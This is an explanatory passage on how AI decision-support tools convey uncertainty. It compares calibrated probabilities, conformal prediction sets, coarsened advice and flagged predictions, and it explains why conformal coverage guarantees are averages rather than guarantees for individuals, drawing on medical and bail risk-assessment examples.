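Say the trader gains $1,000 on a car that covers its loan and loses $3,000 on one that does not. Buying is then profitable on average only if the chance of a shortfall is below 25%. Suppose half the cars on offer have a 20% chance of a shortfall and half have a 50% chance, for an average of 35%. If she cannot tell them apart, she buys nothing, because the expected loss per car is 0.35 × 3,000 − 0.65 × 1,000 = $400. The interval does not help her because it is the same for every car. If the tool showed the probability of a shortfall, she would buy only the 20% cars and gain an average of $200 on each. Since those are half the cars, showing the probability is worth $100 per car on offer.

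A tool can reduce this problem by showing more than one interval. The 50% interval would run from about $18,600 to $21,400 for the first car and from about $17,000 to $23,000 for the second. Intervals at enough levels amount to a full distribution, which any buyer can use to work out the chance of falling short of her own loan. A single probability is simpler, but the tool's designers have to know in advance which amount matters.

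A rational user needs only the posterior probabilities, meaning the probabilities of the states given the signal, because the expected loss of each action depends on the signal only through them. Real tools cannot supply the true posterior, so the practical substitute is a calibrated probability, one that matches how often the event happens among the cases assigned that probability. A user who wants the lowest average loss and has no other information can do no better than to take it at face value.

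Calibration alone does not make a probability useful. A tool that gave every car a 35% chance of a shortfall would be calibrated, but it would not help the trader tell which cars are riskier. Calibration can also be hard to achieve. The scores that neural networks assign to categories are often badly calibrated, and Hullman and colleagues note that the data needed for full calibration grows exponentially with the number of categories. Conformal prediction sets need much less data because their guarantee is weaker.

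The framework also allows a good decision to turn out wrong. Hullman and colleagues imagine a doctor who judges from a photograph that melanoma is the most likely diagnosis, when the patient actually has psoriasis. The doctor may still have made the best use of the information. Studies that only count correct answers, including most of those below, do not account for this and treat all errors as equally serious.

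### Three ways to read the same set

Prediction sets omit even more than intervals do, because they don't show which of their labels are more likely. Hullman and colleagues conclude that even a rational user has no single correct way to act on a prediction set. In their example, three possible states, A, B and C, have probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 before any signal arrives. The user then sees the 95% prediction set {B, C}.

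To see how much the reading matters, suppose the states are diseases and a doctor can choose among four treatments. One of them, a broad drug, works fairly well against diseases B and C but is dangerous for patients with A.

| Treatment | Loss if A | Loss if B | Loss if C |
|---|---|---|---|
| For A | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| For B | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| For C | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| Broad drug | 200 | 4 | 4 |

Without the set, treating for A has the lowest expected loss. With it, three of the strategies that Hullman and colleagues describe lead to three different treatments:

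| How the doctor reads {B, C} | A | B | C | Best treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the tool's track record | 4% | 38% | 58% | For C |
| Gives the set 95% and keeps the earlier odds within it | 5% | 63% | 32% | For B |
| Rules out A and splits the rest equally | 0% | 50% | 50% | Broad drug |

The first doctor knows how often this set has appeared with each disease. Suppose the tool outputs {B, C} for 2% of patients with A, 30% of those with B and 90% of those with C. Multiplying these rates by the earlier probabilities gives 0.01, 0.10 and 0.15, and dividing each by their total gives the percentages in the table. These are the best estimates anyone can make from the set alone, but few doctors will know the rates.

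The second doctor gives B and C 95% between them, in their original ratio of two to one, and leaves 5% for A. This treats the 95% as if it applied to this particular set, and it ignores the possibility that the tool produces this set far more often for C than for B. The third doctor forgets that the set can be wrong, so the dangerous drug looks best.

A doctor might also give some credence to diseases that resemble those in the prediction set. Or she might use the set to decide where to look, which helps when there are a thousand possible labels and she has time to consider only a few. Hullman and colleagues therefore do not reject sets. People may misuse probabilities too, and someone who tends to treat a high probability as certainty may consider more alternatives when she sees a list.

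### Choosing the best worst case

A user who cares more about avoiding bad outcomes than about the average can follow a clear rule, which is to choose the action whose worst result within the prediction set is least bad. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) consider a decision maker who wants a limit on her loss that holds with a chosen probability, such as 95% (known in finance as "value at risk"). They prove that if she knows only the set and its marginal coverage, no other rule gives a better guarantee in the least favourable situation consistent with that coverage.

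In the example, the worst loss within {B, C} is 20 for the treatment for A, 10 for the treatment for B, 12 for the treatment for C and 4 for the broad drug, so the rule selects the broad drug.

Kiyani and colleagues also prove that a set can keep all the information such a user needs. If the designer builds the set well, this rule achieves the best guarantee any method could. Calibrated probabilities remain the right signal for users who want the lowest average loss, so the two results are compatible. But a well-built set depends on the user's losses, and it may not consist of the labels the model ranks highest. As with the factory's output, a designer who knows those losses could have the software recommend the action directly.

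The broad drug also exposes a weakness in the goal itself. A limit that holds in 95% of cases places no restriction on the other 5%, when the patient may have A and the loss is 200. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, replace the limit with expected loss. For a set that misses with probability α, they show that the largest expected loss consistent with its coverage is:

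worst loss inside + α × (worst loss outside − worst loss inside)

The second term applies only when the worst loss outside the set is larger. With α at 0.05, the example gives:

| Treatment | Worst loss inside the set | Loss outside the set | Largest expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| For A | 20 | 0 | 20.0 |
| For B | 10 | 20 | 10.5 |
| For C | 12 | 20 | 12.4 |
| Broad drug | 4 | 200 | 13.8 |

The doctor should now treat for B. The formula assumes that the set misses the true condition at most 5% of the time among patients with the same features. Wang and Dobriban acknowledge that this generally cannot be guaranteed, so they apply the rule to sets with marginal coverage. In computational tests that included medical diagnosis, the rule produced fewer critical mistakes than the worst-case rule, especially where errors outside the set had serious consequences.

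Both results assume that the action does not change the outcome. This is reasonable for a diagnosis, but not for the length of a hospital stay, which depends on whether the surgeon operates. In *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions*, Zheng and Jin (2026) give the user a separate prediction set for each action. Even if each set has 90% coverage, a user who chooses the action whose set looks best may pick overoptimistic sets more often than the others. With two actions, the set she picks could miss the outcome in up to 20% of cases. Zheng and Jin show that the relevant coverage is for the outcome under the action she chooses, and they adapt conformal prediction to provide it.

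These theorems describe what an ideal user should do with a set, but they don't show that people do it. A doctor with four treatments and two diseases can work out in her head which treatment has the best worst case. With twenty diseases and unfamiliar losses, she would probably need the software to do it.

### When the user knows something the model does not

The argument for probabilities is strongest when the user has no information beyond the model's. But organisations often keep a person in the process because they expect her to know more, and then even a perfectly calibrated probability can mislead her. Suppose a tool gives a patient a 30% risk of a disease, and 30% of patients with similar records do have it. If the doctor also sees that this patient is grey and short of breath, the right probability is higher. Hullman and colleagues point out that a doctor who acts on the tool's figure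 may do worse than one who trusts her own information.

A doctor could combine the tool's score with her own judgement, but this is hard when her confidence and the tool's are poorly aligned. Suppose that among patients with a 30% score, the disease is present in 40% of those she thinks are probably healthy and in only 25% of those she thinks are probably ill. A sensible doctor would worry more about the second group, even though the disease is less common there. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, measure this misalignment by looking for pairs of situations in which both the tool and the person are at least as confident in the second as in the first, but the event is less frequent in the second. The largest such drop is the maximum alignment error, which in this example is 15 percentage points.

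They tested whether alignment matters in an online card game with 703 participants. In each of 24 rounds, a participant saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. The participant then saw an AI system's confidence that the card was red and could revise the guess. A correct final guess earned one point and a wrong one lost one point, with each point worth 12 pence.

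The AI confidence was calibrated for all three main groups of about 100 people, but the researchers manipulated which cards participants saw. For example, the AI confidence was 60% for two piles, one with about 70% red cards and the other with about 50%. In the group with the worst alignment, the sample from the redder pile tended to contain fewer red cards than the sample from the other pile. Participants' own confidence was therefore misleading in the cases where it could have added information to the AI confidence. The maximum alignment error was 0.20 in this group, compared with 0.10 and 0.06 in the other two.

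When participants' first guess was not the pile's majority colour, those in the two better-aligned groups switched to that colour more often, by at least 15 percentage points. A fourth group played the rigged version with AI confidence values that the researchers had corrected using other participants' stated confidence. This correction reduced the maximum alignment error to 0.12 but raised the share of best final guesses by only about 2 points. Alignment evidently matters, but the large effect came from a game designed to disrupt it, and the correction had only a small effect. Intervals have the same limitation, because they too rest only on the information in the model.

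A single probability also does not show how much evidence supports it, which is why the Partnership on AI wanted ranges around defendants' risk scores. Hullman and colleagues suggest that such a range may help when the user can wait and gather more information.

### Coarser advice

All of this assumes that users can use a number well. If they cannot, they may make better decisions with less information. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) propose dividing an algorithm's scores into a few categories at carefully chosen cut-offs and telling the user only which category the case falls into.

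Coarser advice can help a user who gives her own judgement too much weight, though it would not help an ideal user, who can always ignore detail she does not need. Suppose a loan officer averages her own estimate of the chance of repayment with the AI system's score, although the system already takes into account everything she knows. She should approve any loan with a score above 50%. If her own estimate is 30% and the score is 60%, the average is 45% and she wrongly refuses. Now suppose she learns only that the score is above 50%, and she knows that such scores average 80%. Her average becomes 55% and she approves. The coarse message leads her to the right decision because it groups a mildly favourable score with strongly favourable ones.

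The coarse message can also lead her to the wrong decision. If her own estimate is 10% and the score is 95%, the full score brings her to 52.5% and she approves, but the coarse message brings her only to 45%, so she does not. Whether users gain overall depends on how often each kind of case occurs.

Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that if the designer knows the officer's own estimate and she does not weigh the evidence correctly, some yes-or-no message always does better than the full score. The designer rarely knows the estimate. In that case, they show that the best cut-off is approximately the score at which someone with no other information would be indifferent between approving and refusing:

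cut-off = loss from a bad loan / (loss from a bad loan + gain from a good loan)

The approximation holds if small changes in the cut-off hardly affect who follows the advice, and if the people who follow it see roughly the same mix of cases as everyone else. The designer does not need to know which bias the officer has.

They tested the idea in late 2024 with 149 American loan specialists, who had an average of 12 years' experience. Each specialist decided on real past applications from the lender Home Credit, ten for practice and then ten under each of five forms of advice, in random order. Specialists earned a 10-cent bonus for each correct decision, which meant approving a loan that the borrower had repaid on time or refusing one that the borrower had not. Because both kinds of error lost the same bonus, the recommended cut-off under the theory was 50%.

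| Advice shown | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 67.8% |
| Full score, 0 to 100 | 69.8% |
| Whether the score was above 30 | 68.8% |
| Whether the score was above 50 | 73.8% |
| Whether the score was above 70 | 66.6% |

The yes-or-no message at 50 beat the full score by 4 percentage points, or about 3 after the researchers adjusted for differences between the applications. Decisions were also about 7% faster. The other two cut-offs did not help, so the benefit depended on the choice of cut-off, not just on simplicity. The full score was not significantly better than no advice, which weakens the case for simply showing the probability.

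Approving every application would have been correct 66% of the time, and always following the AI score would have been correct 82% of the time. The specialists had no useful information that the AI system lacked, so the best policy in this experiment was to leave them out. Showing them coarser advice instead of the full score closed about a third of the gap between their accuracy and that 82%. The experiment does not show what would happen if the specialists had known something valuable that the system did not, such as why an applicant had a gap in employment.

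Dreyfuss and Hoong also report a conflicting result from a concurrent study by Agarwal and colleagues, in which members of the public checked facts and coarser advice was no better than the full score. The two studies differ in task, participants and form of coarsening, so it is hard to say which difference explains the results.

Many users may not want the coarser version. When the 149 specialists were offered a choice at the end of the loan experiment, 69 took the full score, 45 took a yes-or-no message and 35 took no AI advice. Those who chose the yes-or-no message gave up an average of 3.8 cents of each 10-cent bonus to have it.

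The cut-off also suits only one balance of losses and gains. If a bad loan costs nine times what a good one earns, the officer should lend only to applicants with at least a 90% chance of repaying, and cannot identify them from advice that says only "above 50". This is a serious drawback where the stakes differ from case to case.

### Restricting the user to the set

*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) describes a system that lets users only partly decide when to trust the algorithm. The system builds a conformal prediction set and requires the user to choose a label from it. If the set is {B, D}, for example, a doctor may diagnose only B or D.

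The advantage is that the designer can control the balance between two kinds of error. The user is certain to be wrong when the set omits the true label, and may still choose wrongly when the set includes it. Her accuracy is therefore:

accuracy = coverage × share of correct choices when the set contains the true label

Lower coverage gives smaller sets, which make choosing easier. Suppose that when a set contains the correct option, users pick it 85% of the time at 95% coverage, 93% of the time at 90% coverage and 98% of the time at 80% coverage. Multiplying each rate by its coverage gives an overall accuracy of about 81%, 84% and 78%. The best coverage is the one with the highest overall accuracy, and it need not be a conventional level such as 95%.

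Finding the best coverage level means testing the system on people. The version in the experiment used 120 calibration images, which allow 120 different coverage levels. To avoid trying every level separately, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez assume that someone who picks the right label from a set would also have picked it from any smaller set that still contained it. They can then use one answer to infer what would have happened at many other levels. By starting with the middle level and repeatedly halving the range, they need about seven answers to get some information about all 120. Nobody can check the assumption directly, because it concerns what the same person would have done with a different set. But people in the experiment were more accurate with smaller sets, except on very easy images.

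The experiment compared a strict version of the system with a lenient one that added the option "Other", which let people name a label outside the set. 2,751 people made 194,407 predictions about distorted photographs from 16 categories, such as clocks, boats and bottles. People were right 76.0% of the time without help, compared with 84.8% for the classifier that produced the sets.

People did better with the strict version at every competitive coverage level. The lenient version let them answer correctly when the set omitted the true label, but they consistently did so less often than they answered wrongly when the set contained it. Apparently they did not know well enough when to leave the set. The participants were not experts, though, and they were looking at everyday objects. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez call for studies with specialists such as doctors.

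If the purpose of a set is to help someone choose correctly, the most probable labels may not be the best ones to include. De Toni, Okati and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets*, give an example with three labels whose probabilities are 40%, 35% and 25%. The expert never confuses labels 2 and 3 with each other, but she often mistakes either of them for label 1. Her accuracy with different sets is:

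| Set | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| {1} | 40% |
| {1, 2} | 41% |
| {1, 2, 3} | 49% |
| {2, 3} | 60% |

The best set leaves out the most likely label. Conformal prediction would not normally produce it, because with the usual scores it adds labels in order of probability. De Toni and colleagues prove that finding the best set is NP-hard in general, which means that no fast method is known and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Finding a set guaranteed to be reasonably close to the best is also NP-hard. They offer a faster procedure that adds labels one at a time, using a table of the expert's typical mistakes. The procedure's estimate of her accuracy is always at least as high with its sets as with those from conformal prediction, and in simulations it came close to the best sets.

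The example also shows how poorly such a set conveys uncertainty. A doctor who saw {2, 3} would conclude that disease 1 was unlikely, when it is the most likely of the three. Every patient with disease 1 would get the wrong diagnosis so that other patients could get the right one more often. This may be acceptable for sorting photographs, but it would be hard to defend to the patients with disease 1.

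### Withholding or flagging uncertain predictions

A system can also treat its certain and uncertain predictions differently. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of doing this. Under selective abstention, the system withholds an uncertain prediction and the person decides alone. Under selective friction, it shows the uncertain prediction with a yellow warning flag.

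Both need a threshold for uncertainty. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, Sargeant and colleagues use entropy, which is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when p is 50%:

entropy = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

With a threshold of 0.9, for example, the system would withhold or flag every prediction between about 32% and 68%.

People follow bad advice, so there is a case for withholding recommendations that are likely to be bad. This helps only if people do better alone in those cases, and Sargeant and colleagues say they often don't. An uncertain prediction can still contain useful information, which withholding discards. An intermediate option is to give a recommendation only when the score is extreme and otherwise show just the score. This can help in a model by McLaughlin and Spiess, described by Dreyfuss and Hoong, in which people face an extra penalty for being wrong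 after going against a recommendation.

The same threshold can affect groups differently. A lender's records may contain less data on applicants from a minority, so more of their scores fall in the uncertain range. If the lender withholds uncertain scores, these applicants go to manual review more often, where they wait longer and depend more on which loan officer they get. Two equally creditworthy people could go through different procedures because the lender has served one group more than the other. Sargeant and colleagues expect a similar pattern in predictions of reoffending, where women and racialised communities may be under-represented in the data.

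Flagging uncertain scores keeps everyone in the same procedure, but a loan officer may treat a flag as a reason to refuse an applicant whose score is favourable. If flags appear more often for minority applicants, this harms the people the flags should protect. An officer could also use a flag to approve someone whom the model had underrated for lack of data, but Sargeant and colleagues are not optimistic about this. They cite evidence that most human overrides either are no better than random or favour groups that are already advantaged, although a small number of decision makers do outperform the model.

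Sargeant and colleagues conclude that flagging uncertain predictions is easier to justify under Britain's Equality Act 2010 than withholding them. A neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. An organisation that withholds predictions would have to explain why it did not choose a less harmful alternative, such as recalibrating the model, setting different thresholds for different groups, or flagging. This is a legal argument based on hypothetical systems, and they say it is uncertain whether flags improve decisions in practice.

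### What the user gives up

Each of these designs limits the user's discretion to a different degree. A flag leaves her both the prediction and the decision. Coarser advice leaves her the decision but removes information she might have used. When the system withholds advice, she has full control but no help. The strict set removes options, so at 95% coverage a doctor could not record the correct diagnosis for one patient in twenty, even if she was sure of it.

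Those patients may also be the ones who need her most. Marginal coverage allows the misses to cluster among unusual cases, such as a rare disease with few examples in the training data, where an experienced doctor may have the greatest advantage. The photograph experiment could not measure this loss because its participants had no special knowledge.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez compare their system to the automatic controls that prevent pilots from taking certain actions. But a pilot can usually see why a steep dive is forbidden, while a doctor may have no idea why a diagnosis is missing from the list. A strict system would also be hard to reconcile with Article 14 of the EU's AI Act once that article applies to high-risk uses, because overseers must be able to disregard or override the output. People did worse with the lenient version, which offers the obvious solution of letting them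 choose something outside the list.

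## What an interval can say about a single case

A decision usually concerns one person, and a doctor cannot tell from an average error rate how far to trust one prediction. This is largely why people want prediction intervals, but an interval's coverage is an average too. If a patient sees "6 days, 90% interval 3.6 to 8.4 days", conformal prediction does not guarantee that she herself has a 90% chance of going home within that range, though she will naturally read it that way. No useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about how outcomes depend on patients' features. When the outcome is yes or no, a valid prediction set for one person often contains both answers. If conditions change, even the average coverage is no longer guaranteed.

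### Average coverage and coverage for one patient

Marginal coverage is the share of all cases in which the interval contains the outcome. Conditional coverage is the same share among cases with the same features as the one in hand. Let X stand for the new patient's features, Y for her outcome and C(X) for the interval she gets. The two requirements, at the 90% level, are:

marginal: P(Y is in C(X)) ≥ 90%

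conditional: P(Y is in C(X), given that X = x) ≥ 90%, for practically every x

A procedure can meet the first requirement and badly fail the second. Suppose that 90% of a hospital's patients are routine and have 93% coverage, while the other 10% have several illnesses at once and only 63% coverage. The average is still on target:

0.90 × 93% + 0.10 × 63% = 83.7% + 6.3% = 90%

A complicated patient's outcome has a 37% chance of falling outside the prediction interval, compared with 7% for a routine patient's, but the display doesn't show this difference. Overall coverage could be the same even if the intervals contained the outcomes of all the routine patients and none of the complicated ones.

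Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, imagine a doctor who tells each patient how far a drug will lower their blood pressure, for example by 10 to 15 points. Ranges with 95% marginal coverage are right for 95% of patients overall, but they could still be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as such patients are rare and the ranges for older people are right more than 95% of the time. Other people's accurate ranges don't help a young patient whose own range is wrong. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, gives the example of a 5% error rate that is 10% for men and 0% for women, and remarks that both can be unhappy with the 5%. The men get more errors than they expected, and the women probably get wider ranges than they need.

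The guarantee also averages over the random choice of calibration cases. In the earlier worked example, a hospital set its margin at the 90th-smallest of 99 errors. If those 99 patients happened to be unusually predictable, the margin is too small for every later patient until somebody recalibrates. A formula from Vovk implies that, with 99 calibration patients and a 90% target, the hospital can be 95% confident only that its true coverage is at least about 85%. With 999 patients, the figure is about 88%.

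For these reasons, Hullman and colleagues consider it an error to call conformal intervals or sets "personalized" or "individualized", as some applied papers do, including Banerji and colleagues' proposal for clinical tools. The 90% is the procedure's success rate over many patients and many possible calibration samples. Hullman and colleagues compare the mistake to a common misreading of confidence intervals, that 95% is the probability that one particular interval is right. The width of an interval may vary from patient to patient and so carry some information about each case, but the guarantee is still not specific to the individual patient. A hospital could accurately tell a patient, "Of all our patients, about nine in ten go home within the range we give them."

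### Why nobody can guarantee coverage for each patient

Vovk proved in 2012 that the obvious remedy, a method that guarantees conditional coverage, cannot be useful if it has to work for every possible population. Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman proved a closely related result at about the same time.

Two imaginary hospitals illustrate the reason. Suppose the patient's record contains measurements so precise that no past patient had exactly the same record, and a method uses the first hospital's data to give her an interval of 3 to 10 days. The second hospital is identical except that patients whose records are almost exactly like hers stay for 1,000 days. These patients are so rare that the past data almost certainly contains none of them, which makes the two hospitals' data look the same. The method therefore gives her the same interval at the second hospital, even though she would stay there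 for 1,000 days.

A method that guarantees 90% coverage for every record in every possible hospital has to allow for the second hospital, so its interval must include 1,000 days at least 90% of the time. The same argument applies to 2,000 days, or a million. Vovk's theorem shows that, for practically every record with no exact duplicates, the method gives a prediction of infinite length with a probability of at least 90%. For categories, the set must include each label at least 90% of the time, however implausible the label is. With 20 possible diseases and a 95% level, the set would contain at least 19 on average.

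The hospital can still get conditional coverage in two ways. If the record contains only a few coarse features, such as sex and ward, many past patients will share the new patient's exact record, and the hospital can calibrate on them alone. Otherwise, it has to assume something about the population. The classical regression formula gives conditional coverage if the relation is a straight line and the scatter is bell-shaped and equal everywhere. A weaker assumption, that similar patients have similar outcomes, gives approximate conditional coverage with enough data. Either assumption rules out the second hospital, but the data cannot fully confirm either one. An interval can therefore be right for the individual, but its user has to trust a model of the patients, which conformal prediction was meant to avoid.

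Barber and colleagues asked whether a more modest guarantee would be attainable. They no longer required 95% coverage for each patient, only for every subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of the population, however anyone might define it. One crude method certainly works, which is to use 99.5% intervals for everyone. They miss in 0.5% of cases, and even if all the misses fell within one such subgroup, they would amount to only 5% of it:

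0.5% / 10% = 5%

If errors follow a bell curve, these intervals are 43% wider than ordinary 95% ones. To protect every subgroup that makes up at least 1% of the population, the hospital would need 99.95% intervals, which are 78% wider. The increase would be larger for real hospital stays, which have a long tail. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do essentially better than this crude one on average width. Like the impossibility theorem, their result concerns guarantees that hold for every population. A method may have good conditional coverage on a particular hospital's patients, but nobody can guarantee it in advance.

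### What coverage by group can repair

The hospital can avoid this problem by naming the groups in advance. It can divide the calibration patients into, say, routine and complicated cases, sort the errors in each group separately, and take a margin from each. The argument about ranks then applies within each group. In the example above, the intervals for complicated patients would widen until their coverage rose from 63% to 90%, and those for routine patients could narrow a little, since their 93% coverage is higher than necessary. Separate margins have almost no drawback when both groups are large.

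Reliable coverage is harder to achieve for small groups. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) points out that minority groups often start with lower coverage because the model had fewer examples of them to learn from, and that separate calibration becomes erratic when few of them are in the calibration data. If a group has only 19 calibration patients, the hospital can be 95% confident only that their true coverage is at least about 77%, by the same calculation that gave 85% for 99 patients. Methods that calibrate many groups jointly have the same limit. A bound in *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) includes an allowance for error that doubles when the group's share of the population halves.

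Separate calibration works only if each patient is in exactly one group, but a 23-year-old woman with diabetes is in the groups of young patients, women and diabetics. Barber and colleagues proposed calculating a margin for every sufficiently large group a patient belongs to and giving her the widest. This secures coverage in all of them, but according to *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023), it can be impossible to compute in practice and can produce intervals that are far too wide. That paper offers a more precise method for overlapping groups, and *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the idea to groups defined partly by the outcome. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) describes such work as partially bypassing the impossibility result, which seems fair. The guarantee still applies only to the groups that someone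 listed. Barber and colleagues show that if the list is flexible enough to pick out almost any collection of patients, the hospital is left with the crude method.

Groups defined by the outcome matter most when the categories are very unequal in size. In *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025) studied how to identify plants from photographs, using a collection of 1,081 species. The collection has thousands of pictures of some species and only a handful of others, and most of the threatened species are among the rare ones. Marginal coverage weights each species by its share of the photographs, so a procedure can leave rare species out of its sets almost every time and still reach 90% coverage. A hospital would face the same problem with a rare and aggressive cancer.

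Calibrating each species separately fixes this, but it makes the sets very large. At the 90% level, a species needs at least nine calibration photographs before the rule can exclude it. If 500 species had fewer than nine, every set would contain all 500 of them, whatever the photograph showed. One compromise, from Ding and colleagues, divides the model's probability for each species by its share of all photographs. Suppose the model gives 10% to a plant that makes up 5% of all photographs and 2% to one that makes up 0.01%. The ratios are 2 and 200, so the rare plant has priority. This method keeps the marginal guarantee and gives rare species a better chance of inclusion for a given average set size, but it no longer guarantees 90% coverage for each species.

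Even if coverage were perfect for every group, it would still be an average over the patient's group. Intervals that contain the true outcome for 90% of women under 25 may contain it for far fewer of those with a heart defect. Full conditional coverage, which holds for every combination of recorded characteristics, would still be an average over people whose records match hers, and they may differ from her in ways the records omit.

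### When the outcome is yes or no

The longest dispute over what a group's statistics show about one member has been in the courts, where the outcome usually has only two possible values. Suppose a calibrated tool gives a defendant a 30% risk of missing a court date. A prediction set that contains only "no" will be right for 70% of such defendants, and one that contains only "yes" will be right for 30%. The only set that is right for at least 95% of them is {yes, no}, which gives the judge no new information. The same is true of every risk between 5% and 95%.

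Conformal prediction guarantees only marginal coverage, which is an average over all cases. It can appear to do better here because it may give this defendant the set {no}, but that set would be wrong for 30 in every 100 defendants like him. The judge would still see it labeled "95%", because accurate predictions for other people would bring the average up to that level.

In 2007 Hart, Michie and Cooke used very wide individual intervals to question the tools that predict violence. Such tools place people in risk groups, and the developers reported a confidence interval for the rate of violence in each group. Hart, Michie and Cooke argued that courts judge individuals and need a margin of error for each of them. They calculated one with a formula that the statistician Edwin Wilson had published in 1927 for estimating a rate. If a proportion p of n people reoffend, the 95% interval for the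 underlying rate is:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √((p(1 − p) + z²/4n) / n)) / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

For the group, n is the number of people in it. For the individual, they set n to 1. Here is the calculation for three invented groups of 100 people:

| Share who reoffended | Interval for the group (n = 100) | "Individual" interval (n = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% to 17% | 0% to 83% |
| 30% | 22% to 40% | 2% to 90% |
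| 50% | 40% to 60% | 5% to 95% |

If a man in the 30% group could have a risk anywhere from 2% to 90%, as in the last column, it is hard to see why a court should pay attention to the group at all.

But the calculation does not measure what it seems to, because n in the formula is the number of people whose outcomes produced the rate p. With n = 1, the observed rate can only be 0% or 100%, never 30%, since one person either reoffends or does not. The formula also roughly amounts to adding four imaginary people to the data, two who reoffended and two who did not. They hardly affect the result for a group of 100, but with n = 1 they outnumber the real person four to one, which is why the three ranges in the last column are so similar. The ranges would be almost as wide for the best tool imaginable. Hart and colleagues acknowledged problems with the procedure, but replied that developers had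 built the tools in a way that left no appropriate method for evaluating them.

A later version of the argument used the prediction interval from ordinary regression. If a formula predicts from a man's height that he weighs 80 kg, his actual weight may be anywhere from 60 to 100 kg, and this range is informative. For reoffending, the same reasoning gives a range from almost 0 to almost 1. Defenders of the tools answered in 2010 that the range is this wide because there are only two possible outcomes, so it can't be used to judge a tool's quality. They imagined a test that sorted offenders perfectly into one group with a 94% risk and another with a 6% risk. The test would transform the work of courts and prisons, yet the 95% interval for every person in both groups would run from 0 to 1.

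The defenders were right about this, and their point applies to any prediction set for a yes-or-no outcome. The probability is the useful information, and a set at a conventional level discards it. But the critics' original question is still valid, even though their arithmetic was wrong. The defenders' own example of a bin of coins shows why. Half the coins come from a machine whose coins land heads 60% of the time, and half from a machine whose coins land heads 40% of the time. After 10,000 flips of coins from the bin, a tester would estimate the rate of heads at 50%, give or take one percentage point. That is an excellent estimate for the bin as a whole, even though no coin in it has a 50% chance of heads.

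### Intervals around the probability itself

A tool can put a range around the 30% instead of around the outcome. Such a range can measure either how precisely the data determine the average risk of people with a given record or how much those people differ from one another.

The first kind is common in medicine. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* describes CRASH, an online tool for patients with head injuries. For a hypothetical 54-year-old, it estimates a 59% risk of death or severe disability within six months, with a 95% interval of 47.7% to 69.3%. The width reflects the limited number of patients used to fit the model. This is knowledge uncertainty, which developers can estimate by resampling their data.

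The same article shows how strongly an interval's width depends on the amount of data. Two models predicted the risk of dying within 30 days of a heart attack. One used records of 40,830 patients and the other used a random 500 of them, of whom 35 had died. The model based on 500 patients gave one person a risk of 24%, with an interval of about 8% to 58%. A doctor who saw only the 24% might treat the risk as moderate, though the data are consistent with anything from a fairly low risk to a very high one. Even with a large dataset, the interval can be wide for a patient with an unusual combination of features, because few people in the data resemble her.

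Uncertainty about the model can also change the best estimate. In the article's example, a man will have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer is at least 5%. The fitted equation gives him a risk of 5.1%. Averaging the risks over all the versions of the model that the data allow gives 4.7%, so he should decline. Such reversals are most likely when the risk is very close to the threshold, as it is here.

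With enough data, an interval for the average risk of people with the same record shrinks towards zero width. An interval for one person's risk does not, because people with the same record can have different risks. In *Closer than they appear*, Lum, Dunson and Johndrow (2021) used arrests in Kentucky to measure how much these risks differ. Data with only one outcome per person cannot show this. If 35 of 100 defendants miss court, each may have had a 35% risk, or some may have had a 10% risk and others 70%. But many people in Kentucky were arrested and released several times. If some repeatedly miss court and others with similar records never do, their underlying risks probably differ.

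The data covered about 463,000 arrests followed by release from mid-2014 to the end of 2018, 20.7% of which led to a missed court date. Lum and colleagues fitted a model in which each person's risk of missing court depended on recorded features, such as age, pending cases and earlier missed dates, plus a personal deviation that stayed the same over time. The estimated deviations are large enough that, among people whose recorded features correspond to a typical risk of 20%, the middle 95% of personal risks run from about 4% to 52%.

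This matters because courts act on groups. Kentucky's tool, the Public Safety Assessment, sorted people into six groups, and the rates of missed court dates in 2018 rose from 8% in the lowest group to 36% in the highest two. The confidence intervals around these rates were only one to three percentage points wide, so most of the groups were clearly distinct by the usual standard of validation. But the probability that a person's own risk lay in the range for their assigned group was only 0.25. When Lum and colleagues formed groups from their own model's predictions, this probability rose to 0.32 or 0.39, depending on how they drew the boundaries. The Public Safety Assessment was most reliable for the lowest and highest groups, and people in the lowest group had a 61% chance of belonging there.

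Lum and colleagues also tried to divide people into two groups whose individual 95% intervals did not overlap, one below a risk of 25% and one above it. They could place only 7% of arrests in either group because the rest were too uncertain. This is a strict test, and they note that comparing people in pairs might separate more of them. Observing more releases of each person would narrow the intervals only slowly. For someone with a true risk of 20%, the court would need about 100 releases before the average interval was less than ten percentage points wide.

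These results depend on the assumption, which Lum and colleagues adopt openly, that each person has a stable risk of their own. That is a philosophical commitment as well as a statistical one. They got nearly the same results with a very different assumption about the shape of the deviations, and they argue that letting personal risks change over time would only have added uncertainty. The suspicion raised by the critics of 2007 was therefore reasonable, even though their calculation was wrong. Lum and colleagues judge the critics' statistical arguments ill-formulated but accept that uncertainty about the individual is important.

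### Whether to disclose a wide interval or stop using the tool

Very wide intervals can be a reason to show them to the tool's users, or a reason not to use the tool for decisions about individuals at all, even with a warning.

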